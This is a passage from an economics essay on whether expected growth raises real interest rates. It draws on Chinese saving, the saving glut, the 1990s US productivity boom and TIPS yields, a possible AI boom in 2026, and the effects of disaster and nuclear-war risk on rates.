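Households also lacked insurance. State firms had once provided housing, medical care and pensions, and many workers lost these benefits when the firms shrank. A family that might face a large hospital bill has a reason to save however fast its income is growing. But this motive would have to be very strong to explain deposit rates near zero. Lowering the real rate from 10% to zero in the formula for precautionary saving, with σ at 1, requires a standard deviation of about 45 percentage points in a family's yearly consumption growth. The formula assumes a bell curve and so understates the effect of a small chance of ruin, but the lack of insurance was probably only part of the explanation.

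Another possibility is that people take time to get used to being richer. If a family saves 20% of its income, and then its income doubles while its spending rises by only 60%, it will save 36%. *Saving and growth with habit formation* (Carroll, Overland and Weil, 1995) showed that faster growth can raise saving if people judge their consumption partly against what they consumed in the past. Carroll and Weil also found that households with predictably faster income growth save more, which the standard theory does not explain. But *Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences* (Dynan, 2000) found no evidence of such habits in American families' food spending from one year to the next. Habits may take longer than a year to form, and they may not show up clearly in food spending.

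Even strong habits would not remove the link between growth and interest rates. Suppose people care about C/Hʰ, where H is past consumption and h, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of habit. When growth is steady, the Ramsey rule becomes:

r = ρ + g × [1/σ − h × (1/σ − 1)]

With 9% growth and σ at 0.5, the real rate is 19% without habits and 10% with the strongest habits. If σ is 1, habits make no difference. Habits can help explain why saving rose as growth picked up, but not why savers accepted a return near zero for decades.

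The division of income also mattered. Workers' share of Chinese output fell from 59% in 1998 to 47% in 2007, so more of the gains went to firms and their owners, who had the most profitable uses for savings.

### Capital flowed away from growth

Other fast-growing countries besides China also lent abroad, although in theory such countries should borrow from abroad. Gourinchas and Jeanne (2013), in *Capital Flows to Developing Countries*, found that capital did not flow more to the developing countries that invested and grew more. The paper's 2007 version found that, if anything, capital flowed more to those that invested and grew less. Gourinchas and Jeanne called this the allocation puzzle and traced it to differences in national saving and to governments' accumulation of reserves.

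One explanation is that business owners in these countries cannot insure themselves against the failure of their own firms. Benhima (2013), in *A Reappraisal of the Allocation Puzzle through the Portfolio Approach*, showed that this risk alone could produce the pattern. An owner with most of their wealth in one factory wants to keep the rest somewhere safe, and an American government bond is safer than anything at home. A Bank of Canada paper, *Capital Flows to Developing Countries: Is There an Allocation Puzzle?*, instead starts from scarce consumer credit. In its model, fast-growing developing countries buy more safe assets, and the world's risk-free interest rate falls. Growth that everyone expects can therefore still lower the yield on safe bonds.

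### The saving glut and its critics

In *The Global Saving Glut and the U.S. Current Account Deficit*, Bernanke (2005), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, used the surplus of saving to explain low interest rates worldwide. He argued that the financial crises of the 1990s had turned developing countries from borrowers into lenders. Their governments sold debt to their own citizens and used the money to buy American bonds as protection against another crisis. Oil exporters were earning more than they spent, and ageing rich countries were saving for retirement. When share prices collapsed in 2000, firms wanted to invest less, so real interest rates had to fall until somebody was willing to borrow all this money. The table gives his figures for current account balances in billions of dollars.

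| | 1996 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −120 | −413 | −666 |
| Japan | 66 | 120 | 172 |
| Germany | −14 | −29 | 104 |
| All developing countries | −90 | 131 | 326 |
| China | 7 | 21 | 56 |
| Middle East and Africa | 1 | 75 | 116 |

China accounted for only about 12% of developing countries' move into surplus between 1996 and 2004. Its surplus became very large only afterwards, when American real yields had already fallen a long way. Timing is also a problem for the broader explanation that a global surplus of saving lowered real rates. Obstfeld points out that real rates in rich countries began to fall no later than the early 1990s, before the Asian crisis, and kept falling long after the crisis's effects should have faded.

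China's net lending alone was also probably far too small to explain the fall in real rates. Obstfeld uses estimates in which a fall of a tenth in the real rate, say from 4% to 3.6%, reduces saving by 3% and raises investment by 5%. On these estimates, the amount people wanted to save at any given rate must have risen by 6.7% of world output to explain what happened to rates and saving between 1992 and 2007. China's surplus in 2007 was about 0.6% of world output, and an increase in desired saving of that size would lower a real rate of 3.7% by only about 0.1 points. The estimates are rough, and current accounts record what countries lent rather than what they wanted to save.

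The kind of assets China bought may have mattered more than its net lending. In most years up to 2014, its central bank bought foreign assets worth more than the current account surplus, because private money was also flowing in. It wanted safe government bonds rather than shares or factories. McCauley (2018), in *The 2008 crisis*, reports that foreign governments and central banks put $1.7 trillion into US government and government-backed bonds from 2000 to 2007, and cites an estimate that these purchases lowered the ten-year yield by 0.8 percentage points in 2005.

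Some economists therefore think the world was short of safe assets rather than oversupplied with saving. This would explain why American real bond yields fell faster after 2001 than companies' earnings relative to their share prices. But Borio (2014), in *The international monetary and financial system*, objects that strong demand for safe assets should have widened the gap between the yields on risky and safe bonds, whereas the gap narrowed before 2008. Obstfeld's account is consistent with both facts, because it holds that central banks wanted safety in those years while private investors were happy to take risks.

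Borio and Disyatat (2011), in *Global imbalances and the financial crisis*, raised the more basic objection that current accounts measure only net flows between countries. If a European bank borrows $100 from an American money market fund and buys $100 of American mortgage bonds, the net flow is zero, even though the bank has helped fund American home loans. They argue that banks created too much credit in this way, and that saving and investment alone cannot explain either the credit boom or market interest rates.

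The evidence on the housing boom favours the explanation based on European banks. McCauley notes that foreign governments' purchases should have encouraged fixed-rate mortgages, but the fixed-rate share of new mortgage bonds fell from 78% in 2001 to 60% in mid-2007. Floating-rate loans suited European banks, which borrowed short-term. This is weaker evidence about government bonds, and McCauley accepts that Treasury yields were lower when official purchases took place, as the saving explanation predicts. *Why so low for so long* (Borio, Disyatat and colleagues, 2019) challenges that explanation more broadly. It examined 19 countries since 1870 and found links between real rates and the usual influences on saving and investment in the past 30 years, but not over the whole period. Lasting shifts in real rates coincided with changes in monetary regimes.

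Ageing fits the long decline better than the Asian crisis does, because it began before the crisis and continued after it. Bernanke cited projections that by 2030 the euro area would have 46 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age, and Japan would have 57. People who expect a long retirement save more beforehand, and firms with a shrinking workforce need less new equipment. But Japanese households had recently been saving less, so Bernanke doubted that ageing explained much of the increase in saving since the mid-1990s. The decline probably had more than one cause.

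### The conundrum of 2004 to 2006

In June 2004 the Federal Reserve began to raise its short-term interest rate, which went from 1% to 5.25% in seventeen steps. Between June 2004 and February 2005, the Fed's rate rose by 1.5 percentage points while the ten-year yield fell by 0.7. Long yields normally rise when the Fed raises its rate, and Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, called their fall a conundrum.

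*Cracking the Conundrum* (Backus and Wright, 2007) reports that the real forward rate for ten years ahead fell by almost one percentage point between June 2004 and June 2005. Over that year, there was little change in professional forecasts of growth five to ten years ahead, or in long-range forecasts of inflation and short-term rates. Yet someone using the Ramsey rule with σ at 1 might have concluded from the fall in the forward rate that investors' expectations of growth a decade later had dropped by the same amount.

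The most likely explanation is a fall in the term premium. In a model that Backus and Wright cite, the premium in the ten-year yield fell from 1.25 points to 0.3 over that year. The yield itself fell less, from roughly 4.7% to 4%, so the part that reflected expected short-term rates must have risen slightly. The gap between the ten-year yield and the Fed's rate narrowed by about three points. The fall in the premium accounted for nearly one of those points, and it flattened the yield curve without any news about growth.

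Backus and Wright suggest that investors felt safer because inflation and monetary policy had become more predictable. Foreign buyers may also have contributed. In *The Interest Rate Conundrum*, Craine and Martin (2008) found that foreigners' growing holdings of Treasury bonds explained more than half of the fall in long yields. Foreign demand for Treasury bonds differs from a general surplus of saving. William Poole, then president of the St. Louis Fed, argued that such a surplus should lower real rates at every maturity. In remarks quoted by Wrightson, he added that the surplus had existed throughout the decade, so it could not explain why long yields suddenly stopped following short ones.

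A similar fall in the premium could hide investors' expectations of an AI boom. By the same model's estimate, the premium in the forward rate for ten years ahead fell from 2.5 points to 1 in 2004–05. In the earlier example of a boom in fifteen years, a 20% chance of the boom raised the forward rate for years 15 to 30 from 3% to 4.5%. An equally large fall in the premium would cancel that entire increase.

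### How much this counts against the Ramsey rule

Falling yields in rich countries are only weak evidence against the rule, because China was still a small part of the world economy. It produced about 4% of world output in 2000 and 6% in 2007. If everyone had faced the same interest rate and σ had been 1, Chinese growth seven percentage points faster than elsewhere would have added about 0.3 to 0.4 points to that rate. The effect on long-term bond yields would have been somewhat larger if investors had foreseen how big China would become. Real rates in rich countries fell by 1.4 points between 2000 and 2007, so other influences could easily have hidden an increase of this size.

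Chinese saving is harder to reconcile with the rule, because the prospect of being richer did not lead people to save less. Many of those who gained most owned firms that they could expand only by saving. Others could not borrow much against their future wages, or feared falling ill or losing their jobs. All of this fits the theory of individual saving, but not a formula with one typical household and one interest rate.

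The rule also assumes that savers can choose between bonds and the investments that produce the growth. But few savers could put money into China's most productive firms. Private companies made little use of the stock market, where large, partly privatised state firms were much more prominent. Capital controls also kept most foreigners out. If investors everywhere had been able to buy into firms earning returns above 20%, many would have sold government bonds to do so, and yields would have risen.

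An AI boom centred on the United States would face fewer of these barriers. Americans can borrow more easily against their homes and future incomes, and American firms can raise money from almost anyone. Real rates should therefore respond more strongly than they did to China's growth, unless the gains go mainly to people who save most of what they receive.

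## The American productivity boom of 1995 to 2004

In the late 1990s the United States had few of the barriers that make Asian interest rates hard to interpret. Its bond market was large and free, ordinary savers could buy shares in the companies behind the boom, and from January 1997 the Treasury sold inflation-linked bonds (TIPS). Their yields peaked at over 4% in 2000, about four years into the boom and around the time economists recognised that computers had raised productivity growth.

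### How forecasters missed it

*AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) dates the boom from about 1996. Output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for eight years, up from 1.7%, which left it 14% above its earlier trend. Growth then returned to its old pace. The data available in 2004 show slower growth but a similar acceleration. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) reports that output per hour outside farming grew by an average of 1.4% a year from 1990 to 1995 and 2.9% from 1996 to 2003.

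The start of the boom did not show up in official statistics at the time. In January 1997 they showed productivity growth of 0.7% for 1996, which statisticians later revised to 2.5%. Every February, economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters predict how fast productivity will grow over the next ten years. Their average forecast was 1.6% in 1995 and only 1.7% in 1999, then jumped to 2.4% in 2000. The Congressional Budget Office raised its long-run forecast from 1.3% to 2.3% between 1995 and 2000.

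Forecasters did no better over shorter periods. Krane (2003) examined five widely cited forecasts and found that at the start of each year from 1996 to 1999, all five underestimated that year's economic growth by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points. Forecasters treated each surprise as temporary and didn't raise their long-run growth forecasts to about 3% until around the turn of 2000, a few months before the economy stalled.

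Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces these forecasts well. Each year, forecasters move their estimate of trend productivity growth 11.5% of the way towards the latest growth rate. Suppose they think the trend is 1.5%, but productivity then grows by 3% every year. Their estimate rises to 1.7% after one year, 2.2% after five and only 2.6% after ten. Such caution is reasonable, because productivity growth typically varies from year to year by about as much as the trend rose in the 1990s. Forecasters had also been slow to recognize the fall in the trend in the 1970s. The president's Council of Economic Advisers took until 1979 to cut its estimate from 2.8% to 1.5%.

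If investors are this slow to recognise faster productivity growth, bond yields can't give early warning of it. In a model by Edge and colleagues, when everyone recognises a rise in productivity growth immediately, long-term real rates rise within a few years and firms cut investment because capital has become more expensive. When people have to learn about the change over time, investment and employment boom while real rates rise only gradually over a decade. The second scenario looks much more like the 1990s, but it assumes that investors knew no more about the economy's prospects than forecasters did.

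### The order of events

The table shows what an observer could have seen each January, except in the third column, which gives the productivity figures as they stood in 2004. The productivity data and the panel's forecasts come from Edge and colleagues. The TIPS yields are the auction results in MNI's *US Data*. The share multiple is again Shiller's ratio of prices to ten-year average earnings.

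| January | Last year's productivity growth, first report | Same year, 2004 data | Ten-year productivity forecast | Ten-year TIPS yield | Share multiple | Ten-year minus two-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% | – | 20 | 0.3 |
| 1996 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.5% | – | 25 | 0.5 |
| 1997 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 28 | 0.6 |
| 1998 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 3.7% | 33 | 0.2 |
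| 1999 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 41 | 0.1 |
| 2000 | 2.8% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 4.3% | 44 | 0.2 |
| 2001 | 4.4% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 37 | 0.4 |
| 2002 | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 30 | 2.0 |
| 2003 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 23 | 2.3 |
| 2004 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 28 | 2.4 |

TIPS were first issued too late to show whether real yields rose before productivity did, but ordinary bonds suggest they did not. The ten-year yield minus forecasters' expected inflation fell from over 4% in January 1995 to under 3% in January 1996, just before the acceleration. TIPS yielded 3.65% at the April 1997 auction and the same in October 1998, more than two years into the boom. The largest yearly rise came between January 1999 and January 2000, as forecasters were changing their minds.

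Investors may have been slightly ahead of the forecasters. *Measuring Equilibrium Real Interest Rates* (Bomfim, 2001) used ten-year and thirty-year TIPS to calculate the real forward rate for the twenty years starting a decade ahead. That rate rose from 3.6% in early 1998 to about 4% in the second half of 1999, only a few months before the higher productivity forecasts appeared. The rise was small and came more than three years after productivity had accelerated.

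Share prices moved much earlier. The multiple rose from 20 to 28 in the two years before January 1997, a useful forecast of the boom at a time when official figures still showed productivity slowing down. *Missing productivity* argues that the unexpectedly strong company earnings of 1996 to 1999 were an early sign of the boom, and that share prices became a bubble only in 1999 and 2000. But total corporate profits in the national accounts stopped growing after 1997, while the multiple kept rising. By 2002, share prices were a poor guide to productivity, which kept growing quickly even as shares lost about half their value between March 2000 and October 2002.

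Evans, a prize-winning forecaster of the time, made some of the optimism explicit in his column *The Economy*, which assumed productivity growth of almost 3% a year. If growth fell back to 1.5%, he warned, share prices probably would not rise over the next decade, and inflation and interest rates would go up. Productivity growth stayed high for several more years, yet American shares were lower at the end of 2009 than at the end of 1999. Evans expected slower growth to raise interest rates, the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts, because he thought productivity growth would hold down inflation.

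The term spread did not signal the boom either. It was small at the start and narrowed as the boom continued. Two-year yields rose above ten-year yields in February 2000 and stayed higher for most of the year, although long-run growth forecasts had just jumped. The Federal Reserve was raising short-term rates, and the Treasury had announced in January that it would buy back long bonds, which pushed their yields down. The inversion did precede the recession that began in March 2001. The spread later widened to over two points because the Fed cut its rate to 1%, not because investors had come to expect a boom in the distant future.

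### Why TIPS yielded more than 4%

Early TIPS were hard to sell, so their yields included compensation for poor liquidity. Sack and Elsasser (2004), in *Treasury Inflation-Indexed Debt*, measured the break-even inflation rate at each auction, which is the inflation rate at which TIPS and ordinary bonds would cost the Treasury the same. In January 1999, a few months after a financial crisis had made investors favor assets they could sell quickly, the break-even rate was only 0.8%. Forecasters expected inflation of about 2.5%, so TIPS offered a much better expected return than ordinary bonds. By January 2000 the break-even rate had risen to 2.4%, and the gap had almost closed.

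Poor liquidity therefore helps explain why TIPS yields stayed high through the crisis of 1998, but it does not explain the peak in 2000, when ordinary bonds also had a high real yield. Their ten-year yield minus expected inflation rose from a little over 2% in January 1999 to about 4.2% a year later. Much of that rise undid the fall in yields during the crisis, when investors rushed into ordinary bonds.

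Sack and Elsasser attribute the rise in TIPS yields in 1999 and early 2000 to monetary policy. The Fed raised its rate from 4.75% in June 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000. But the rate was 5.5% in both January 1998 and January 2000, while the ten-year TIPS yield was 0.6 percentage points higher on the later date. If investors expected the Fed to add another point for two years, the ten-year yield would have risen by only 0.2 points. Tightening should also have had little effect on Bomfim's forward rate, which began ten years ahead. But that rate is sensitive to small errors. If poor liquidity added 0.1 points to the thirty-year yield alone, the forward rate would rise by almost 0.2 points.

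Firms were also borrowing heavily to buy computers and lay fibre-optic cable. Expected growth raises interest rates partly through this demand for capital, because better technology makes firms willing to pay more to borrow. But firms can invest too much. Krane describes business investment swinging abruptly from boom to bust in 2000 and 2001, as companies and investors reassessed what high-technology projects would earn. Between January 2000 and January 2003, the ten-year TIPS yield fell by two percentage points while the ten-year productivity forecast stayed at 2.4%. Yields followed investment and the Fed's rate more closely than they followed the long-run productivity forecast.

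Other influences, including the global surplus of saving, lowered real rates over a longer period. In *A New Normal for Interest Rates?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2017) removed estimated liquidity and term premiums from TIPS yields and still found that the long-run real rate had fallen by about two percentage points over two decades, so better liquidity can't account for that decline.

The federal budget should have pushed yields down during the boom. The government went from a deficit of 1.3% of GDP in fiscal year 1996 to a surplus of 1.3% in 1999, and debt held by the public fell from about 47% of GDP to 38%. Plante, Richter and Zubairy (2025), in *Revisiting the Interest Rate Effects of Federal Debt*, estimate that each percentage point of debt relative to GDP adds about 0.03 points to long-term rates. Laubach had earlier estimated that each percentage point of projected deficit relative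 to GDP adds about 0.25 points. These estimates imply that the improvement in the budget lowered yields by roughly 0.3 to 0.65 points.

This range is rough because the estimates concern projected budgets and ordinary bonds, while the supply of TIPS was growing even as the Treasury paid off other debt. Plante and colleagues also attribute about three-quarters of the effect of debt to the term premium rather than to expected real rates. The surpluses were also partly a result of the boom, which raised tax revenue from incomes and share sales. A boom can therefore offset part of its own effect on interest rates by improving the government's finances.

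### Falling yields in Britain

Britain had sold inflation-linked bonds since 1981, so its market was more established than America's. In early 1997 long British inflation-linked bonds yielded about 3.5%, much like ten-year TIPS. By early 2000 they yielded about 2%, while the American yield had risen above 4%. British productivity growth did not accelerate as America's did, but expected growth in an economy as large as America's should have raised real rates abroad too.

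New pension rules were a major reason for the fall. From April 1997, Britain's Minimum Funding Requirement made company pension schemes value part of their obligations using government bond yields. When yields fell, those obligations grew on paper, and a scheme that held other assets could look short of money. Trustees could avoid this risk by buying long government bonds, including inflation-linked ones. The government was also running surpluses, so it issued few new bonds.

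American bonds were a poor substitute for British ones for British pension funds. They yielded more, but their payments were in dollars and rose with American prices, while the funds owed pensions in pounds that often rose with British prices. Their demand for British bonds could therefore hold British yields well below American ones even without capital controls. Liquidity also complicates the comparison. Pflueger and Viceira (2015) found that yields on inflation-linked bonds in both countries included a significant liquidity premium that changed over time. An observer with only British data would have seen real yields fall by 1.5 points during the largest technology boom in decades.

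### The response to a percentage point of growth

The boom gives several estimates of how much real yields rise when expected growth rises by one percentage point. The table compares changes in yields with changes in the panel's ten-year productivity forecast, using unrounded figures.

| Measure | Change in real yield | Change in forecast | Response per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year TIPS, January 1997 to January 2000 | +0.9 | +1.0 | 0.9 |
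| Ten-year TIPS, January 1998 to January 2000 | +0.6 | +0.8 | 0.7 |
| Distant forward rate, early 1998 to late 1999 | +0.4 | +0.8 | 0.5 |
| First row, adjusted for the budget and a change in statistics | +1.2 to +1.5 | +0.8 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Ten-year TIPS, January 2000 to January 2004 | −2.3 | +0.2 | Negative |

The statistical adjustment matters because in late 1999 the government changed how it measured output. Forecasters said this revision had raised their long-run growth forecasts by about 0.2 percentage points, but that increase did not mean they expected people to be richer. The first row also starts from an unusually low yield, because investors bid for more than five times the amount on offer at the first TIPS auction. The yield was 0.2 percentage points higher at the next auction.

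A reasonable range for the response is therefore 0.5 to 2 points, with about 1 as a central guess. In the Ramsey rule, this corresponds to values of σ between 2 and 0.5, so the boom barely narrows the range economists already considered plausible. It also doesn't rule out a response of zero, because there was only one rise in expected growth, the Fed was tightening at the time, and yields later fell by more than two points without any drop in the forecasts.

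### Lessons for interest rates in 2026

By 2026 Federal Reserve officials were drawing opposite lessons from the 1990s. According to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, distinguished between 1995, when faster productivity growth came as a surprise, and 1999, when people expected it to last. When the growth is a surprise, output rises before spending does, so inflation falls and the Fed can keep rates low. But once people expect to be richer, they spend more in advance, and rates may have to rise. Kevin Warsh, soon to be Fed chairman, argued that AI would hold down inflation and so justified low rates, as Greenspan had argued about computers.

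Klein replied in August 2026 that copying Greenspan would mean raising rates. Nominal rates were much higher in the 1990s than in 2026, although inflation was lower, the budget was tighter and total incomes were growing at about the same pace. Real yields also started the boom well above their 2026 level and rose during it. Klein concluded that if AI did produce a lasting productivity boom, real rates would need to be higher than they were in 2026. He added that even the rates of the 1990s may have been too low, because they encouraged an unsustainable investment boom and helped cause the later housing bubble.

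The rise in yields during the boom supports Klein's argument better than their level does. Klein acknowledges that many forces affect the right level of rates. If ageing, saving and other influences have lowered real rates by two percentage points since the 1990s, a yield of 2% in 2026 could reflect as much optimism about growth as a yield of 4% did in 2000. The change in yields is easier to apply. An investor told Klein that the share prices of the main AI companies implied an extra 1.5 points of productivity growth a year for the next five to ten years. If bond investors came to expect the same for a full decade, and yields rose by 0.5 to 2 points for each extra point of growth, ten-year real yields would rise by 0.75 to 3 points.

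As in 1997, share prices seemed to imply a boom that had not yet appeared in the productivity statistics. Klein calculates that American output per hour grew by about 2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, only slightly faster than its long-run trend. If bond investors learned as slowly as forecasters did in the 1990s, they would have had little reason yet to demand higher yields.

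## Fear of nuclear war and the two effects of catastrophe risk

Fear of a catastrophe can move real interest rates as much as hope of a boom can, but the direction depends on whether people expect to survive. The prospect of extinction raises rates because people have less reason to save if nobody will be left to spend the money. If people instead expect a disaster that would leave them alive but poor, rates fall because savings would be especially valuable afterward. During the Cold War, people lived for decades with the risk of a nuclear war that might have had either outcome.

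### Dying and becoming poor

Under the Ramsey rule, a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the real rate by about one percentage point, however people feel about risk.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that everyone survives but that cuts consumption by 40%. With log utility, an extra dollar is worth 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as much to someone who has lost 40% of their consumption. On average, a dollar next year is therefore worth about 0.67% more than without the risk, so people want to save more, and the real rate falls by about 0.7 percentage points.

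The fall is much larger if people are more averse to risk. Economists measure this with a coefficient γ, which is 1 under log utility and equals 1/σ in the Ramsey rule. When consumption drops to a share b of its old level, the value of an extra dollar is multiplied by b^−γ. If the disaster has a yearly probability p:

fall in the real rate = p × (b^−γ − 1)

With γ at 4 and 60% of consumption left, an extra dollar is worth 7.7 times as much, so a 1% risk lowers the rate by about 6.7 points. The fall keeps growing as b approaches zero. But if nobody survives, an extra dollar is worth nothing, so zero replaces b^−γ in the formula and the rate rises by p. A slightly worse catastrophe can therefore raise interest rates instead of lowering them.

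The table shows how much a government bond's yield changes, in percentage points, for a 1% yearly risk of various catastrophes. The changes are calculated assuming that people don't care about leaving money to others.

| Catastrophe | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Everyone survives and loses 20% of consumption | −0.25 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Everyone survives and loses 40% | −0.7 | −1.8 | −6.7 |
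| Half of people die and the rest lose 40% | +0.2 | −0.4 | −2.9 |
| Everyone survives and loses 40%, and the bond is worthless | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

A nuclear war might resemble either of the last two rows, so even if we knew exactly how likely investors thought one was, we could not tell whether their fear of it had raised or lowered yields.

### Low rates as a sign of fear

In 1985, Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that standard theory could not explain why American shares had earned so much more than government bills, which are loans of a year or less. Thomas Rietz introduced survivable disasters into this branch of economics in 1988, when he proposed that investors feared a rare collapse in which shares would do far worse than bills. Most economists thought the collapses he assumed were too large and too frequent.

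Barro (2006), *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, estimated the risk of disaster by counting actual ones. Across 35 countries over the century, output per head fell by 15% or more 60 times, which implies a probability of 1.7% a year. The average fall was 29%, and the worst, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War, were 64%. With γ at 4, Barro's model predicts a real return on bills of 12.7% if there are no disasters and 3.5% if they are as common as in his data. Actual returns in the large rich economies averaged less than 2% between 1954 and 2004. Fear of disaster may therefore be one reason why the Ramsey rule predicts rates that are too high. In Barro (2020), *r Minus g*, the same kind of model also accounts for safe rates no higher than the economy's growth rate.

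The model's predictions are very sensitive to its assumptions. Lowering γ from 4 to 3 raises the predicted return on bills from 3.5% to 6.1%. If the yearly probability of disaster instead rises from 1.7% to 2.5%, the predicted return drops to −0.7%. Nobody can measure investors' fears precisely enough to rule out an increase of that size.

Barro also used the model to explain why American real rates were low in most major wars. He estimated an expected real return on short-term loans of −6.6% in 1864, −5.7% in 1918 and −6.8% in 1942, and suggested that each war made people more afraid of further disasters. These figures are uncertain because he had to infer expected inflation from the previous year's inflation. In the Second World War, the government also controlled prices and the Federal Reserve held down bond yields.

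### When the government doesn't pay

Savings are valuable in a disaster only if they survive it. Barro found that government bills did well in the Great Depression, with an average real return of 7.5% a year in eight countries, while shares lost 15.3% a year. But bills did badly in the world wars, losing an average of 9% a year in six countries during the First World War and 18% a year in five countries during the Second. Governments rarely defaulted outright, but inflation wiped out much of the real value of their debt.

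A bond can be worth holding against a disaster even if it pays only part of what is owed. If consumption falls by 40% and γ is 1, a payment of 60 cents on the dollar is worth as much to the bondholder as full payment in normal times, so the risk leaves the bond's yield unchanged. If γ is 4, a payment of 13 cents has the same effect. Barro assumed that governments default in 40% of disasters and that bondholders then lose the same proportion as everyone else. Under those assumptions, with γ at 4, a 1% risk of losing 40% of consumption lowers the yield by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 if the bond always pays in full.

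If investors expect to get almost nothing back from a bond, its yield rises because they doubt they will be paid, as with British consols during the wars with France, and not because they have less reason to save. Carmen and Vincent Reinhart had connected low interest rates with fear of disaster. Equitable Growth's *The Fear Factor in Today's Interest Rates* counters that most actual disasters bring inflation, so fear of them is no reason to pay a high price for ordinary government bonds. Inflation-linked bonds would hold their value better, if the government survived and kept its promise.

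### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

The two effects imply different saving behaviour. In a version of Barro's model that includes investment, a greater risk of disaster makes people save more whenever γ is above 1, even though a disaster would destroy part of what they have invested. By contrast, the economist Joel Slemrod argued in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) that the threat of nuclear war shortens people's horizons and so makes them less willing to postpone consumption. He tested this by adding measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for postwar American saving.

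In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, Slemrod (1990) compared 19 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. Private saving was lower where more people thought a world war was likely, after controlling for other influences. A 10% increase in this share was associated with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the net private saving rate.

That effect is too large to believe. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% in 1989. If Slemrod's 10% means ten percentage points, and the polls measure roughly the same belief, American saving should have risen by more than nine points. Instead, American households saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than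 in 1983. The sample has only 19 countries, so a few anxious nations that saved little for other reasons could produce the whole result.

Russett and Slemrod's own evidence comes from telephone surveys in April and October 1990. People who said they feared nuclear war were less likely to be saving and planned to save less, even after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. The study compares individuals rather than whole countries, but its sample was only 431 people, and general pessimism that the controls missed could have caused both the fear and the low saving.

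Russett (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, found that expectations of war reduced American saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993. One of his measures of those expectations was the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* think the world is to catastrophe. Barro refused to use the clock because he thought its settings reflected the editors' politics. The clock also changed too slowly to reflect the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, record that it stood at seven minutes to midnight in 1960 and moved to twelve in 1963.

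All these studies favour the extinction effect over the precautionary one. But they measure saving, and none of them shows that nuclear fear raised interest rates.

### Illness and life expectancy

Better evidence comes from people whose own chances of survival changed. Chow and colleagues collected several such studies. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment reached some places before others, and people who gained access to it saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them what it really was. Americans who expect to die early also save less, even after accounting for their income, cognitive ability and attitude to risk.

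Other studies in the collection concern schooling. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and each extra year of life expectancy raised years of education by 3%. But education is an investment in oneself, and someone who gives it up may instead put the money into a house or business their children can inherit.

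The prospect of extinction should discourage saving more than the prospect of one's own death does, because extinction would leave no heirs. But a patient with a diagnosis has a far clearer idea of the danger than anyone could have of a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe.

### Planning for the futures in which people survive

One objection is that people should ignore the risk of extinction when deciding how much to save. If the world ends, no plan will have mattered, so they should plan for the futures in which it survives.

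This overlooks the spending that people enjoy before the end. Suppose a woman with log utility has $2 million to last forty years. She earns no interest and is not impatient, so she would normally spend $50,000 a year. She then learns that there is an even chance the world will end in ten years. Her best plan is to spend $80,000 a year for ten years and, if she is still alive, $40,000 a year after that. She still saves for survival, but she gives the later years half as much weight because she has only an even chance of reaching them.

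The objection is stronger as a claim about how people behave. Changing her plan benefits the woman only as much as spending about 6% more in every year of her life. If the chance of extinction were 10%, she would do best to spend about $54,000 a year at first, and the gain would be worth only 0.1% of her spending. Many people would not bother, and most would find the subject unpleasant. If few households react, the effect on interest rates depends on professional investors, who have little to gain from betting on extinction.

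### The markets in October 1962

On October 22, 1962, President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Time magazine reported that the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 10.54 points the next day, its biggest drop in four months. That was just under 2%. Gold rose to its highest price of the year in London, and speculators who expected shortages pushed up the futures prices of sugar, grain, copper, rubber and cotton. These speculators were evidently preparing for a conflict that they and their customers would survive.

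American shares had fallen further on single days in May and June 1962 than on any day of the Cuban missile crisis. Burdekin and Siklos still found signs of fear: in one of their models, the crisis lowered average daily returns by almost 0.4 percentage points. Another study, cited by Chow and colleagues, found that shares fell more in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the Cuban missiles.

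A danger that will pass within weeks should affect short-term yields most, because a long bond spreads the same loss over many years. A 1% chance of extinction during the crisis would have raised six-month yields by two percentage points and ten-year yields by 0.1, narrowing the term spread. A 1% chance of losing 40% of consumption would have widened the spread by more than a point, even with log utility. Burdekin and Siklos report that the spreads between Treasury yields were fairly stable apart from sharp one-day rises, especially in the gap between ten-year and six-month yields. The direction of those rises fits a rush into short-term bills better than it fits fear of extinction.

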